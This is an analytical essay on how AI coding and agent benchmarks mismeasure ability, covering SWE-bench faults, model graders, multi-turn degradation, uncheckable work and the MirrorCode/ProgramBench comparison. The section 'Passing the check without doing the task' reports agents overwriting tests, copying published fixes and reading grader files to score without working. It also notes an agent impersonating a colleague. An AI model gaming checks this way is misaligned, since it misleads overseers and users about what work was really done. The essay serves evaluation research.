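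The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Such reviews evidently involve a lot of personal judgement, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. METR therefore divides the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

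After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on somewhat more than half of the issues, and that the maintainers would have merged a patch for a little over a fifth of them, or about a third after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

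METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the human reference rate. With 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 17 and 30 points. Dividing by the rate also assumes that maintainers are equally strict with good patches from people and from AI. The gap is substantial even at 17 points, so the main finding looks solid for these models, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

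The maintainers rejected some patches for not fixing the problem or for breaking other code, and others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. The first two reasons count against the tests even if the benchmark is meant to measure only whether a model can fix the fault. Poor code quality counts against them only if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can do a developer's job.

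METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after the first review. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four passing patches in the earlier study. The typical human patch in the sample changed only about 17 lines, so the study provides little direct evidence about work that lasts days.

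Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasts than its size in 2025. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but METR calls this result shaky. The difference shrinks to about 4 points a year (standard error 12) when the analysis includes only models that led the field at their release.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

The maintainers' rejections suggest that scores on SWE-bench Verified are too generous. OpenAI, which released the benchmark in 2024, later found that many of its tests are too strict. The company announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it recommended that other developers stop too.

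OpenAI had built the set to remove exactly this kind of fault, with three experts reviewing each of 1,699 candidate problems. For the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name failed.
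- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue did not request. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered two others as well.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If none of those 82 could be solved fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

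METR's maintainers found far fewer unfair rejections. They reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for only one of them. The sample is small, but another likely reason for the difference is that a patch that fails only because of an unfair test can still have other faults. Even among patches that passed the tests, the maintainers rejected about half.

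OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Unfair tests make contamination worse, because a model that has memorized the original solution can also supply the names the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter from a later version of the software that the issue did not specify but the tests required.

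OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The next day, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 of its tasks. The most common problem was lenient tests. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so neither checked the new behavior. In another task, the tests required an "is not one of" filter to behave like "is one of", so a correct solution would fail.

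In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, had found faults in 27% of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI's engineers had found them in 34%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80%. Lenient tests could explain some of those passes, and copying could explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

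OpenAI now calls for tasks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation. A test that developers wrote to check one particular change was not designed to recognise every other correct solution. The old scores still have some value, and METR says its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

### Models as graders

Human review is slow and expensive, and tests can't show whether a report is well argued or a design looks right. Many evaluators therefore have an AI model grade the work, usually with a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what earns each score.

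Evaluators often measure how well two graders agree with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the graders agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each grader gives each score. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of runs and agree on 85% of runs. By chance they would agree on 68% ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), so $\kappa$ is 0.17/0.32, or about 0.53. $\kappa$ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For scores from 1 to 5, a weighted version penalises larger disagreements more. With quadratic weights, a difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one.

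In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) used the quadratic version of $\kappa$ to study the grading of long, subjective work. Agents turned design files into working websites, and three models from different companies graded the process in 92 runs. The average $\kappa$ between the graders was 0.46 with eight rubrics written by a model and 0.60 with four rubrics written by experienced front-end engineers.

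The engineers based their criteria on events a grader can find in the record of the run, such as the agent writing down the design's colours and sizes before building any components. Agreement was highest for checking that the website builds (0.67) and lowest for how the agent organised its components (0.34). The two sets of rubrics differed in number and content as well as in who wrote them, so expertise may not explain all of the improvement.

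The rise from 0.46 to 0.60 is a gain in reliability, because these figures measure agreement among the model graders. The graders' agreement with a human expert on individual runs was close to zero, with a $\kappa$ of 0.08 for the finished website and 0.06 for the process. This comparison used only one expert, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's taste.

The model graders agreed more with the expert when their scores were averaged over many runs. In 135 side-by-side comparisons, the expert preferred the websites from OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents to those from Google's, and the graders also ranked Google's agent last. The graders gave Anthropic's agent a small lead over OpenAI's, but the expert's choices showed no clear difference between them. A ranking from model graders can therefore be roughly right even when their verdicts on single runs are nearly useless, but small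 gaps in the ranking may not reflect real differences.

The level of agreement to expect between a model and people depends on how well people agree with one another. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) and *FinTrace* (2026) compared model-human agreement with agreement between people for financial work, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) did so for answers to questions about culture. The papers used different statistics, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

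| What the graders judged | Model with human | Human with human |
|---|---|---|
| Whether financial reports met set criteria (*FinResearchBench II*) | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Quality of final answers on financial tasks (*FinTrace*) | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Task quality of cultural answers (*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*) | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Two subjective qualities of the same answers (*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*) | 0.21 and 0.24 | about 0.36 for both |

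On the financial work, models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. The *FinTrace* figure slightly favors the model because it compares the model with the consensus of several people, which is less noisy than one person's opinion. On the cultural answers, models came close to the human level for task quality but fell well short on the subjective criteria.

A detailed rubric also seems to help models agree with human graders. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between a model's grades and human experts' grades rose from 0.20 to 0.63 when the model had a rubric. The initial correlation was low because the grading prompt came from someone without financial expertise.

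Evaluators can make grading more consistent by dropping the criteria on which graders disagree. *FinResearchBench II* keeps a criterion only if three models reach the same verdict when they apply it. Human experts also disagreed on 60% of the items that split the models, so the rule removes many unclear criteria. It may also remove the questions that call for professional judgement, and the test would then cover less of what it is meant to measure.

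In *DRBench Pro* (2026), model-graded scores ranked research reports much as three experts did, with average rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83. But an automated judge can rank work well and still score it much too high, as the Remote Labor Index's judge did. A buyer who wants to know how much work an agent can take over therefore needs people to judge at least a sample of its work.

### Passing the check without doing the task

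Agents sometimes pass a check without doing the task, for instance by finding a published solution or changing the files that determine the score. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer's freelance jobs without completing any of them, by overwriting the tests. Hiding the tests from the agent, as SWE-bench does, prevents some of this but does not stop an agent from looking up the answer.

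Evaluators therefore read the records of successful runs, but they handle suspicious ones in different ways. When METR estimates time horizons, it corrects the scores of runs in which the agent exploited the scorer. In its 2025 comparison, it left out runs in which the agent had found the original human patch online. For the second version of their benchmark, Li and colleagues checked successful runs for access to the grader's files and replaced the affected results with clean reruns.

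These choices can produce different scores. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs, ten of them by using an exploit. Counting those ten as failures gives 30%, and leaving them out gives 30 of 90, or 33%. With reruns, the score could range from 30% to 40%, depending on how many of the ten tasks the agent can do without an exploit. Counting exploits as failures suits a customer, who got no useful work from those runs. Reruns are more useful to a safety assessor, because an agent that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task without it.

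## Clear instructions, feedback and context: what test tasks leave out

A computer can score a task only if someone has already decided what counts as a correct result, so benchmark tasks tend to have clear goals. The agent also often gets everything it needs at the start and works without interruption. The realism that critics say these tasks lack covers at least four features, and a task can have one without the others.

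The table varies one feature at a time, using the tabulate fault that misaligns the headers. In the tidy version, the agent can run a command that reports whether its repair passes the tests but doesn't reveal them.

| Feature | Tidy version | Untidy version |
|---|---|---|
| How fully the request states the goal | "Line up the headers when the user hides a named index column" | "The headers look wrong" |
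| How quickly and cheaply the agent can check its progress | It can run the command at any time | The result of the command arrives a week later |
| How much background knowledge the work assumes | A document explains how the library handles index columns | Only the maintainers know how it does so |
| Whether other people or a changing environment affect the work | Nobody else touches the code | Another developer is rewriting the same function |

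A task can have an automatic scorer for the evaluator without giving the agent quick feedback. For example, hidden tests can score a repair in seconds even if the agent receives no feedback until the run is over.

### The same request, all at once or in pieces

The best-controlled evidence is about instructions. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces that together contained the same information. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the production rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

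Another AI model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Nobody told the model under test that more details were coming. Laban and Hayashi tried 15 models on up to six kinds of task, running each instruction ten times in each format. On average, scores were 39% lower when the request came in pieces. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the four kinds of task with a right answer. It was one of the strongest models they tested.

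| Task | Original request | Pieces listed in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| Writing database queries | 97.3% | 94.9% | 43.8% |
| Calling software functions | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| School maths | 90.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |

Listing the pieces in a single message hardly changed the scores, so the rewording can't explain the drop.

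The format also changed the ranking of the models. On function calls, the open model Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0% when it received the original request and 71.0% when it received the request in pieces. This moved it from 3 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to 35 points ahead. A benchmark with only complete instructions would have shown both models near the maximum score and would not have revealed this difference.

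Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi took the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores as its aptitude, which is roughly its best case. They defined unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that solves a problem in five conversations and fails in the other five has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 on that problem. When the request came in pieces, unreliability more than doubled while average aptitude fell by 16%, so the models could still solve most of the problems on a good run.

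On a bad run, a model typically guessed at the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then stuck to it. Laban and Hayashi tested a remedy on GPT-4o, which averaged 93% on four kinds of task when given the original request whole and 59% when given it in pieces. Adding a final message that repeated every piece raised the average to 77%, recovering about half of the loss. That message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation must itself have lowered the score. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect when they filled a model's history with wrong answers. Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in their experiment, but when requests came in pieces, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 lost about as much as the others.

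Real users rarely give a request one fact at a time, but in a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and its smaller version did worse even when the request came in just two pieces. The simulation was also easier than real use in some ways. The simulated user eventually supplied every detail, and the conversation counted as a success if any answer was right, so the model often had several tries. But a real user might point out a wrong assumption, while the simulated user only revealed the next piece.

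Laban and Hayashi point out that most benchmarks with multi-turn conversations don't require the model to combine details scattered across turns into one answer, because each turn is a subtask that an evaluator could score separately.

The models in this experiment are now old, but the problem seems to persist in newer ones. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even frontier models do worse in conversation than on complete requests. They largely closed this gap in small models of 3 to 14 billion parameters by using each model's own answers to the complete request to train its answers in conversation. After this training, the models reached 92–100% of their performance on complete requests. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, likewise attribute the problem to a mismatch between what the user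 means and what the model assumes, not to a lack of ability.

A customer who explains a job bit by bit still gets the worse result. But the models already had the underlying skill and training could bring it out, so this weakness may not last long, which matters to a forecaster.

### What an insider already knows

METR's first time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), included a small experiment on background knowledge, in which maintainers and outside contractors were timed on issues from METR's internal code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. AI agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would.

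This makes a large difference to anyone who applies a time horizon to their own work. The invented model from the explanation of METR's equation has a horizon of 64 minutes, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.7 per doubling of human time. A maintainer might consider giving it a job that the maintainer could do in 15 minutes. For a 15-minute task, the equation predicts success 81% of the time. But a contractor would need between 75 minutes and four and a half hours for the same job, and for tasks of that length the equation predicts success between 46% and 19% of the time.

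The likely explanation is that an agent starts a task knowing about as little of the project as a contractor does. Differences in skill could also explain some of the gap between the two groups of people, and the set of issues was small, so I would not rely on the exact factor.

Background knowledge can also distort a measured trend. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suggest that the human times for SWE-bench Verified, which reflect how fast a maintainer would work, may be underestimates, especially for the easier tasks.

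Suppose a newcomer needs an hour to get to know the code. A fix that takes a maintainer 15 minutes then takes the newcomer 75 minutes, five times as long, while a fix that takes the maintainer four hours takes the newcomer five hours, only a quarter longer. If a model's horizon rises from the first fix to the second, it doubles four times in maintainer time but only twice in newcomer time, so progress would look twice as fast when measured in maintainer time.

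### Messiness ratings

Kwa and colleagues also rated METR's longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, whether it limits a resource, and whether the environment changes during the work. Among tasks that take people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. But success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

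A combined score doesn't show which kind of messiness hurts performance. The comparison also covers a narrow range of messiness. In Transformer, Witkin notes that METR's paper lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, starting with automatic scoring. Even the messiest tasks in the suite have a scorer, and none involves a conversation with another person. The similar trends are therefore encouraging for moderately messy software work, but they provide little evidence about a project with a vague goal and several colleagues.

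Kwa and colleagues classified the causes of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, compared with only two for o1. However, o1 gave up too early in 16, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 failed on harder tasks. Still, it fits their impression that newer models respond much better to feedback but struggle when a task offers no clear feedback or when they have to find information that nobody has mentioned.

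There is the least evidence on how agents handle other people and changing surroundings. Laban and Hayashi's simulated user only hands over the request and has no plans or opinions that the model must take into account. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" to get around a missing colleague shows that agents can fail badly at working with others, but we can't tell from one run how often this happens.

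### Judgement without a quick check

Some work can't be checked quickly because its value depends on expert opinion or becomes clear only much later. Kinniment and colleagues included tests of such work in METR's November 2026 update.

In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful. Yet METR rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than actual usefulness, since the two findings would otherwise conflict. It would help to know how many human researchers' designs the same staff would find useful, because human work doesn't always pass review either. When maintainers reviewed code for METR, they accepted only 68% of the patches that people had written.

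In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. LMCA, a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, measures this skill on questions that have no agreed answer. According to Epoch AI, it contains 560 texts that each defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts in the relevant fields gave the arguments 2,140 ratings. A model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. LMCA is the main benchmark of the three in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Anthropic's alignment blog presents as a way to evaluate reasoning that gets no practical feedback.

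A model can reach the human level on such a test without judging as well as an expert. If two experts' ratings correlate at $\rho$, then under classical test theory a model that perfectly predicted the average of many experts would have a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with any one of them. For $\rho = 0.5$, that is 0.71. The model would agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other because its ratings contain none of their individual quirks. It could do this by learning what experts tend to like, without being able to spot a good argument that most of them would miss.

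Faisal reports that METR has only a few judgement tests, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. For now, the tests are reasonable evidence that models lag behind people on these two kinds of judgement but weak evidence about how long the lag will last.

### Why checkable tasks might overstate general ability

Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to high scores. It is easiest when a program does the scoring, so developers have used it most for coding and maths. Evaluators prefer tasks that a program can score for the same reason. Benchmark tasks therefore resemble training tasks more closely than most other work does. Unless the trained skills carry over fully to other work, a model will do better on the benchmark than its ability at that work would suggest, as METR's Kwa warns.

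The argument depends on how far the skills carry over. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some evidence that they carry over only partly. Progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths, but not in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test that bars outside tools and is less like recent training. Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

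Ease of checking might also explain why models do better than expected on some of METR's tasks. A 2026 analysis of METR's data looked for such a pattern. It used GPT-5.4 to inspect the environment of each longer task and judge about 25 features, including whether the agent could easily check its score, whether known approaches were enough, and whether the task resembled common training tasks. For four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, the analysis then calculated how far actual success rates were above or below those that METR's curves predict based on how long the tasks take humans.

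Hardly any of the features helped explain the differences. The three that had looked most promising in advance had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction to the one expected. Among the rest, only the sufficiency of known approaches reached statistical significance, and it did so only barely and on one of three measures.

This result barely weakens the argument about training, because every task in METR's suite has an automatic scorer, and comparing checkable tasks with one another can't show how much worse models do on uncheckable ones. The result does weaken the narrower idea that easily obtained feedback during a task largely determines which of METR's tasks suit AI. But the margins of error were wide, and mistakes in the human times or in GPT-5.4's judgements could have hidden a real effect. Such mistakes may also explain why Kwa and colleagues found an effect of messiness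 while this analysis found almost none. Their score combined 16 factors, so errors in individual ratings could partly cancel out. The difference may also arise because they studied older models.

### Progress on less checkable work

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, attacks the argument from another side. Todd accepts that AI is worse at tasks that are hard to check, but denies that it is stuck there, and lists examples of rapid improvement:

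- On LMCA, models have improved steadily for three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028.
- In March 2026, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in a legal benchmark from the software company Harvey. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%.
- On a test of research taste, models design experiments to improve an AI system, and better designs reach the same result with less computing power. Progress on this test sped up around the start of 2026.

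Todd gives two reasons to expect this. First, tasks vary in how easy they are to check, and the usual training methods still work when checks are slow or costly, but take longer. Second, models carry over some of what they learn from checkable tasks to other tasks. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

The examples are good evidence that progress extends well beyond coding and maths. But somebody has found a way to score all of these tasks, and once that is possible, developers can train models on similar ones. The list leaves out work that nobody knows how to score, so it can't show whether models are improving at that work. Sales figures avoid this problem, but they measure ability only indirectly. Todd reports that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, but lower expectations or successful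 marketing could explain part of that increase.

Some work that is hard to check today may become checkable. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that simple fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) can bring out a model's ability to evaluate conceptual arguments, and proposes using such judges to reward other models in training. If this works, developers could train models on philosophy much as they now train them on code. But a model could learn to write arguments that score well with the judge without being good. In *LH-Bench*, AI graders' verdicts on individual runs hardly matched an expert's, and a model in training would have many chances to exploit such differences.

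### A lower level or a slower rate

A model can do worse on uncheckable tasks than on checkable ones and still improve just as fast on them, so critics who point to the poor results and optimists who point to the rapid gains may both be right. The table shows a model family that today succeeds on 50% of checkable tasks and 12% of uncheckable ones. Its log-odds of success rise by 2 a year on checkable tasks and by either 2 or 1 a year on uncheckable ones.

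| Years from now | Checkable tasks | Uncheckable, same rate | Uncheckable, half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98% | 73% |

Suppose AI performance on uncheckable work starts one year behind performance on checkable work. If both improve at the same rate, the lag stays at one year. If performance on uncheckable work improves at half the rate, the lag grows to two years after two years and keeps growing. Results from a single date can't distinguish these cases, because both start from the same gap.

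Comparing percentages over time can also mislead. If models improve half as fast on other tasks as on checkable ones, the gap between the two shrinks from 61 percentage points after one year to 27 after three, but only because scores on checkable tasks have reached their ceiling. It is safer to measure the lag, which is how long ago models did as well on checkable tasks as they now do on the others. Over the same period, the lag grows from a year and a half to two and a half years.

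Models did worse on vague requests, messier tasks and both of METR's judgement tests, which is fairly strong evidence that they are less capable at this kind of work. The evidence on whether they also improve more slowly at it is mixed. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends for messy and tidy tasks, though only up to early 2025 and within METR's suite. Todd estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, and expects it to catch up soon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening, because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models can handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But this comparison covers only four months at one company, and some of the apparent widening could come from the extrapolation.

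To settle the question, the same people would have to judge the work of older and newer models on the same uncheckable tasks, without knowing which model produced what. Otherwise, reviewers may raise their standards as they get used to better work, which would make steady progress look like a plateau.

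## Why evaluations of the same models disagree

In May 2026, researchers from Meta and Stanford reported that Claude Opus 4.7 could not fully rebuild any of 200 programs without their source code. By July, Epoch AI and METR had reported that the same model rebuilt a 16,000-line program under much the same conditions, which does not necessarily contradict the earlier result.

Two evaluations of the same model can disagree for six possible reasons, listed below starting with the easiest to rule out.

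1. Sampling noise. If a model passes half of all tasks, its scores on two random sets of 50 tasks will differ by at least 10 points more than a third of the time.
2. Harness and budget. One evaluator may have used better software around the model, or let it spend a hundred times as much.
3. Scoring. The same piece of work can pass one test suite and fail another, or earn 95% under one rule and nothing under another.
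4. Task selection. One set of tasks may be harder, or the evaluators may have removed the unfair ones.
5. Scale. The same improvement can look like a steady line or an explosion, depending on the units.
6. Construct. The two tests may measure different abilities, in which case the scores don't conflict at all.

A difference in ability, the last of the six causes, is hard to establish while any of the other five could explain the same numbers. Several causes usually act together, and evaluators can only separate them by changing one at a time.

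### How much the harness and budget can matter

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by Princeton researchers, provides one of the clearest examples. In one of its tests, CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the project's standard harness and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. With 45 tasks, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to luck.

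The researchers then checked the failures by hand and found that the automatic grader had rejected correct answers. The corrected score was 95%. Changing the harness added 36 points and correcting the scoring added only 17, but in log-odds the two changes were about equally large (1.6 and 1.7). Someone who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model failed at most of this work.

The leaderboard's first large study, in 2025, covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. In it, a higher reasoning setting did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

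METR found that the choice of harness mattered much less on its own suite. In early 2026, it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and neither did significantly better than in METR's simpler harnesses, possibly because most of METR's tasks need little more than a command line, which those harnesses already provide. METR's horizon estimates are also so imprecise that a harness could lengthen a model's horizon by a third without anyone noticing.

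The effect of a harness therefore depends on the model and the tasks, and a correction measured on one benchmark can't be applied to another. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's scores on long 3D scenes held up much better in Codex than in Claude Code.

Budgets vary even more than harnesses. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* notes that many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per attempt, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. One of MirrorCode's own runs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

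### MirrorCode and ProgramBench: the same task under different rules

In both benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a command-line program. The agent can run the original as often as it likes and see the output, but it can't read the source code or use the internet. It has to work out how the program behaves, then design and write a replacement from scratch. An automatic scorer runs both programs on the same inputs and checks whether the replacement behaves like the original.

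*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) tested nine models once on each program. The MirrorCode figures below come from the original study, which *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) and The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describe.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25, chosen to be feasible | 200, collected mostly by an automatic procedure |
| Size | Up to tens of thousands of lines or more | Median 8,635 lines, ranging from 212 to 2.7 million |
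| Material for the agent | The program, its documentation and about two thirds of the tests | The program and its documentation |
| Programming language | Set by the evaluators | The agent's choice |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs, with no time limit | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Pass mark | Every test | Every test |
| Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 0% |

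Sampling noise can't explain a gap of 56 points. A model that passes none of 200 tasks very probably has a true success rate below 1.5% on tasks of that kind. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026) objects that one attempt per task is too few, because results vary from run to run. That is a good reason to ignore small differences between models, such as the one-program difference between Opus 4.7, which almost solved 3.0% of the programs, and Opus 4.6, which almost solved 2.5%.

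The choice of models doesn't explain the gap either, since both tests included Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 came too late for the ProgramBench study. About a week after the launch, it became the first model to solve a task, according to *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Snorkel AI's interview with John Yang. The program was cmatrix, a terminal animation and one of the easiest in the set.

#### Budget and feedback

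Spending differs greatly between ProgramBench and MirrorCode. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program on ProgramBench. On MirrorCode, Epoch AI reports that the model's work on gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees, cost $251 and took 14 hours, more than twice as long as ProgramBench allows.

Yet the limits did not cut short any of Opus 4.7's runs on ProgramBench. All 34 runs that ran out of time were by Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Yang and colleagues found that agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of all runs, and they conclude that the limits did not artificially hold the models back.

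This rules out the time limit as the explanation for Opus 4.7, but more work might still have helped. An agent stops when it thinks it has finished, and on ProgramBench it sees no failing tests that would show otherwise. On MirrorCode, Epoch AI gives the agent a tool that scores its code against the visible tests without ending the session. An agent that sees 40 failures has a reason to continue and a list of what to fix. The feedback an agent gets may therefore affect how much of its budget it uses.

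Spending more without that feedback doesn't seem to be enough. On ProgramBench, Sonnet 4.6 spent about seven times as much per program as Opus 4.7 but came close to solving only about half as many. A proper test would have the same model work longer on the same programs, but neither benchmark's published results include such a test.

#### Passing every test

MirrorCode and ProgramBench both count a program as solved only if it passes every test. In MirrorCode's best-known result, the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a rare case in a command for editing dates, according to a footnote by Epoch AI. Gotree therefore counts as unsolved on MirrorCode, and would also on ProgramBench. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, which seems fair, but it is not comparable with a count of fully solved programs.

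The same ambiguity may explain a conflict between two accounts of MirrorCode. Clark quotes the developers as writing that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large programs. Both accounts could be true if pkl is one of the large programs and the rebuilt version failed a test or two.

A more lenient pass mark barely narrows the gap. If 95% of the tests were enough, Opus 4.7's result on ProgramBench would rise from 0% to 3%. On MirrorCode, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and another four had a run above 99%. (These counts take the best run by any model, so they flatter the models somewhat.)

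The visible tests probably matter much more. ProgramBench hides all of its tests, a median of 770 per program. MirrorCode hides 34% on average, which would be 262 of 770. Suppose that an agent fixes every failure it can see, and that its program has the same independent chance of passing each hidden test.

| Chance of passing each hidden test | Passes everything with 770 hidden | Passes everything with 262 hidden |
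|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04% | 7% |
| 99.9% | 46% | 77% |
| 99.99% | 93% | 97% |

A program that is 99% right almost never passes in the first column but passes one time in fourteen in the second. The real effect could be smaller because failures tend to cluster. For example, a missing command fails all of its tests at once. The effect could also be larger, because fixing a visible failure often fixes hidden ones. Nobody has run the same programs both ways, so the table shows only that visible tests could make a large difference.

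Yang and colleagues measured how much stronger tests changed scores on ProgramBench. An agent wrote the tests, using the original source code to find parts of the program that no test had reached. Some early tests were so weak that a program that did nothing useful could pass them. When the agent had to revise its weak tests, the share that this dummy program passed fell from 18.5% to 3.7%. The revision also lowered the scores of four frontier models by 20 to 30 percentage points, although their ranking stayed the same. Pass rates from different benchmarks are therefore risky to compare, because a decision most readers never hear about can change them this much.

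#### Whether the programs can be rebuilt at all

Yang and colleagues treat the original program as the complete specification, so a test may check for any behaviour that is observable and consistent. They argue that any line between meaningful behaviour and accidents of implementation is subjective, and that the agent can always run the program to see what it does. They contrast this with an early version of MirrorCode, whose developers hand-picked four programs that a human engineer could feasibly rebuild.

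An agent gains little from being able to run a command if it doesn't know the command exists. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 ProgramBench tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand, but *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives a counterexample. The tests for seqtk, a tool for handling biological sequences, cover two subcommands, hrum and kfreq, that the agent's documentation doesn't mention.

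We can't estimate how common the problem is from one counterexample among 200 programs. But when a program counts as solved only if every test passes, even very rare unfair tests would matter. If one test in a thousand were unfair, and the unfair tests were scattered at random, 54% of programs with 770 tests would contain at least one, and no agent could fairly solve those programs.

Unfair tests could therefore explain many of the zeros. They can't easily explain why Opus 4.7 reached the lenient pass mark of 95% on only 3% of the programs, because a program with 770 tests can fail 38 of them and still reach that mark. On most of the programs, Opus 4.7 must have missed a lot of behaviour that it could have discovered.

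*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* proposes several remedies, including showing the agent some of the tests, giving more weight to important ones, and checking whether other software still works with the rebuilt program. The last remedy is appealing because it would ignore differences that no user would notice.

#### Size, selection and memory

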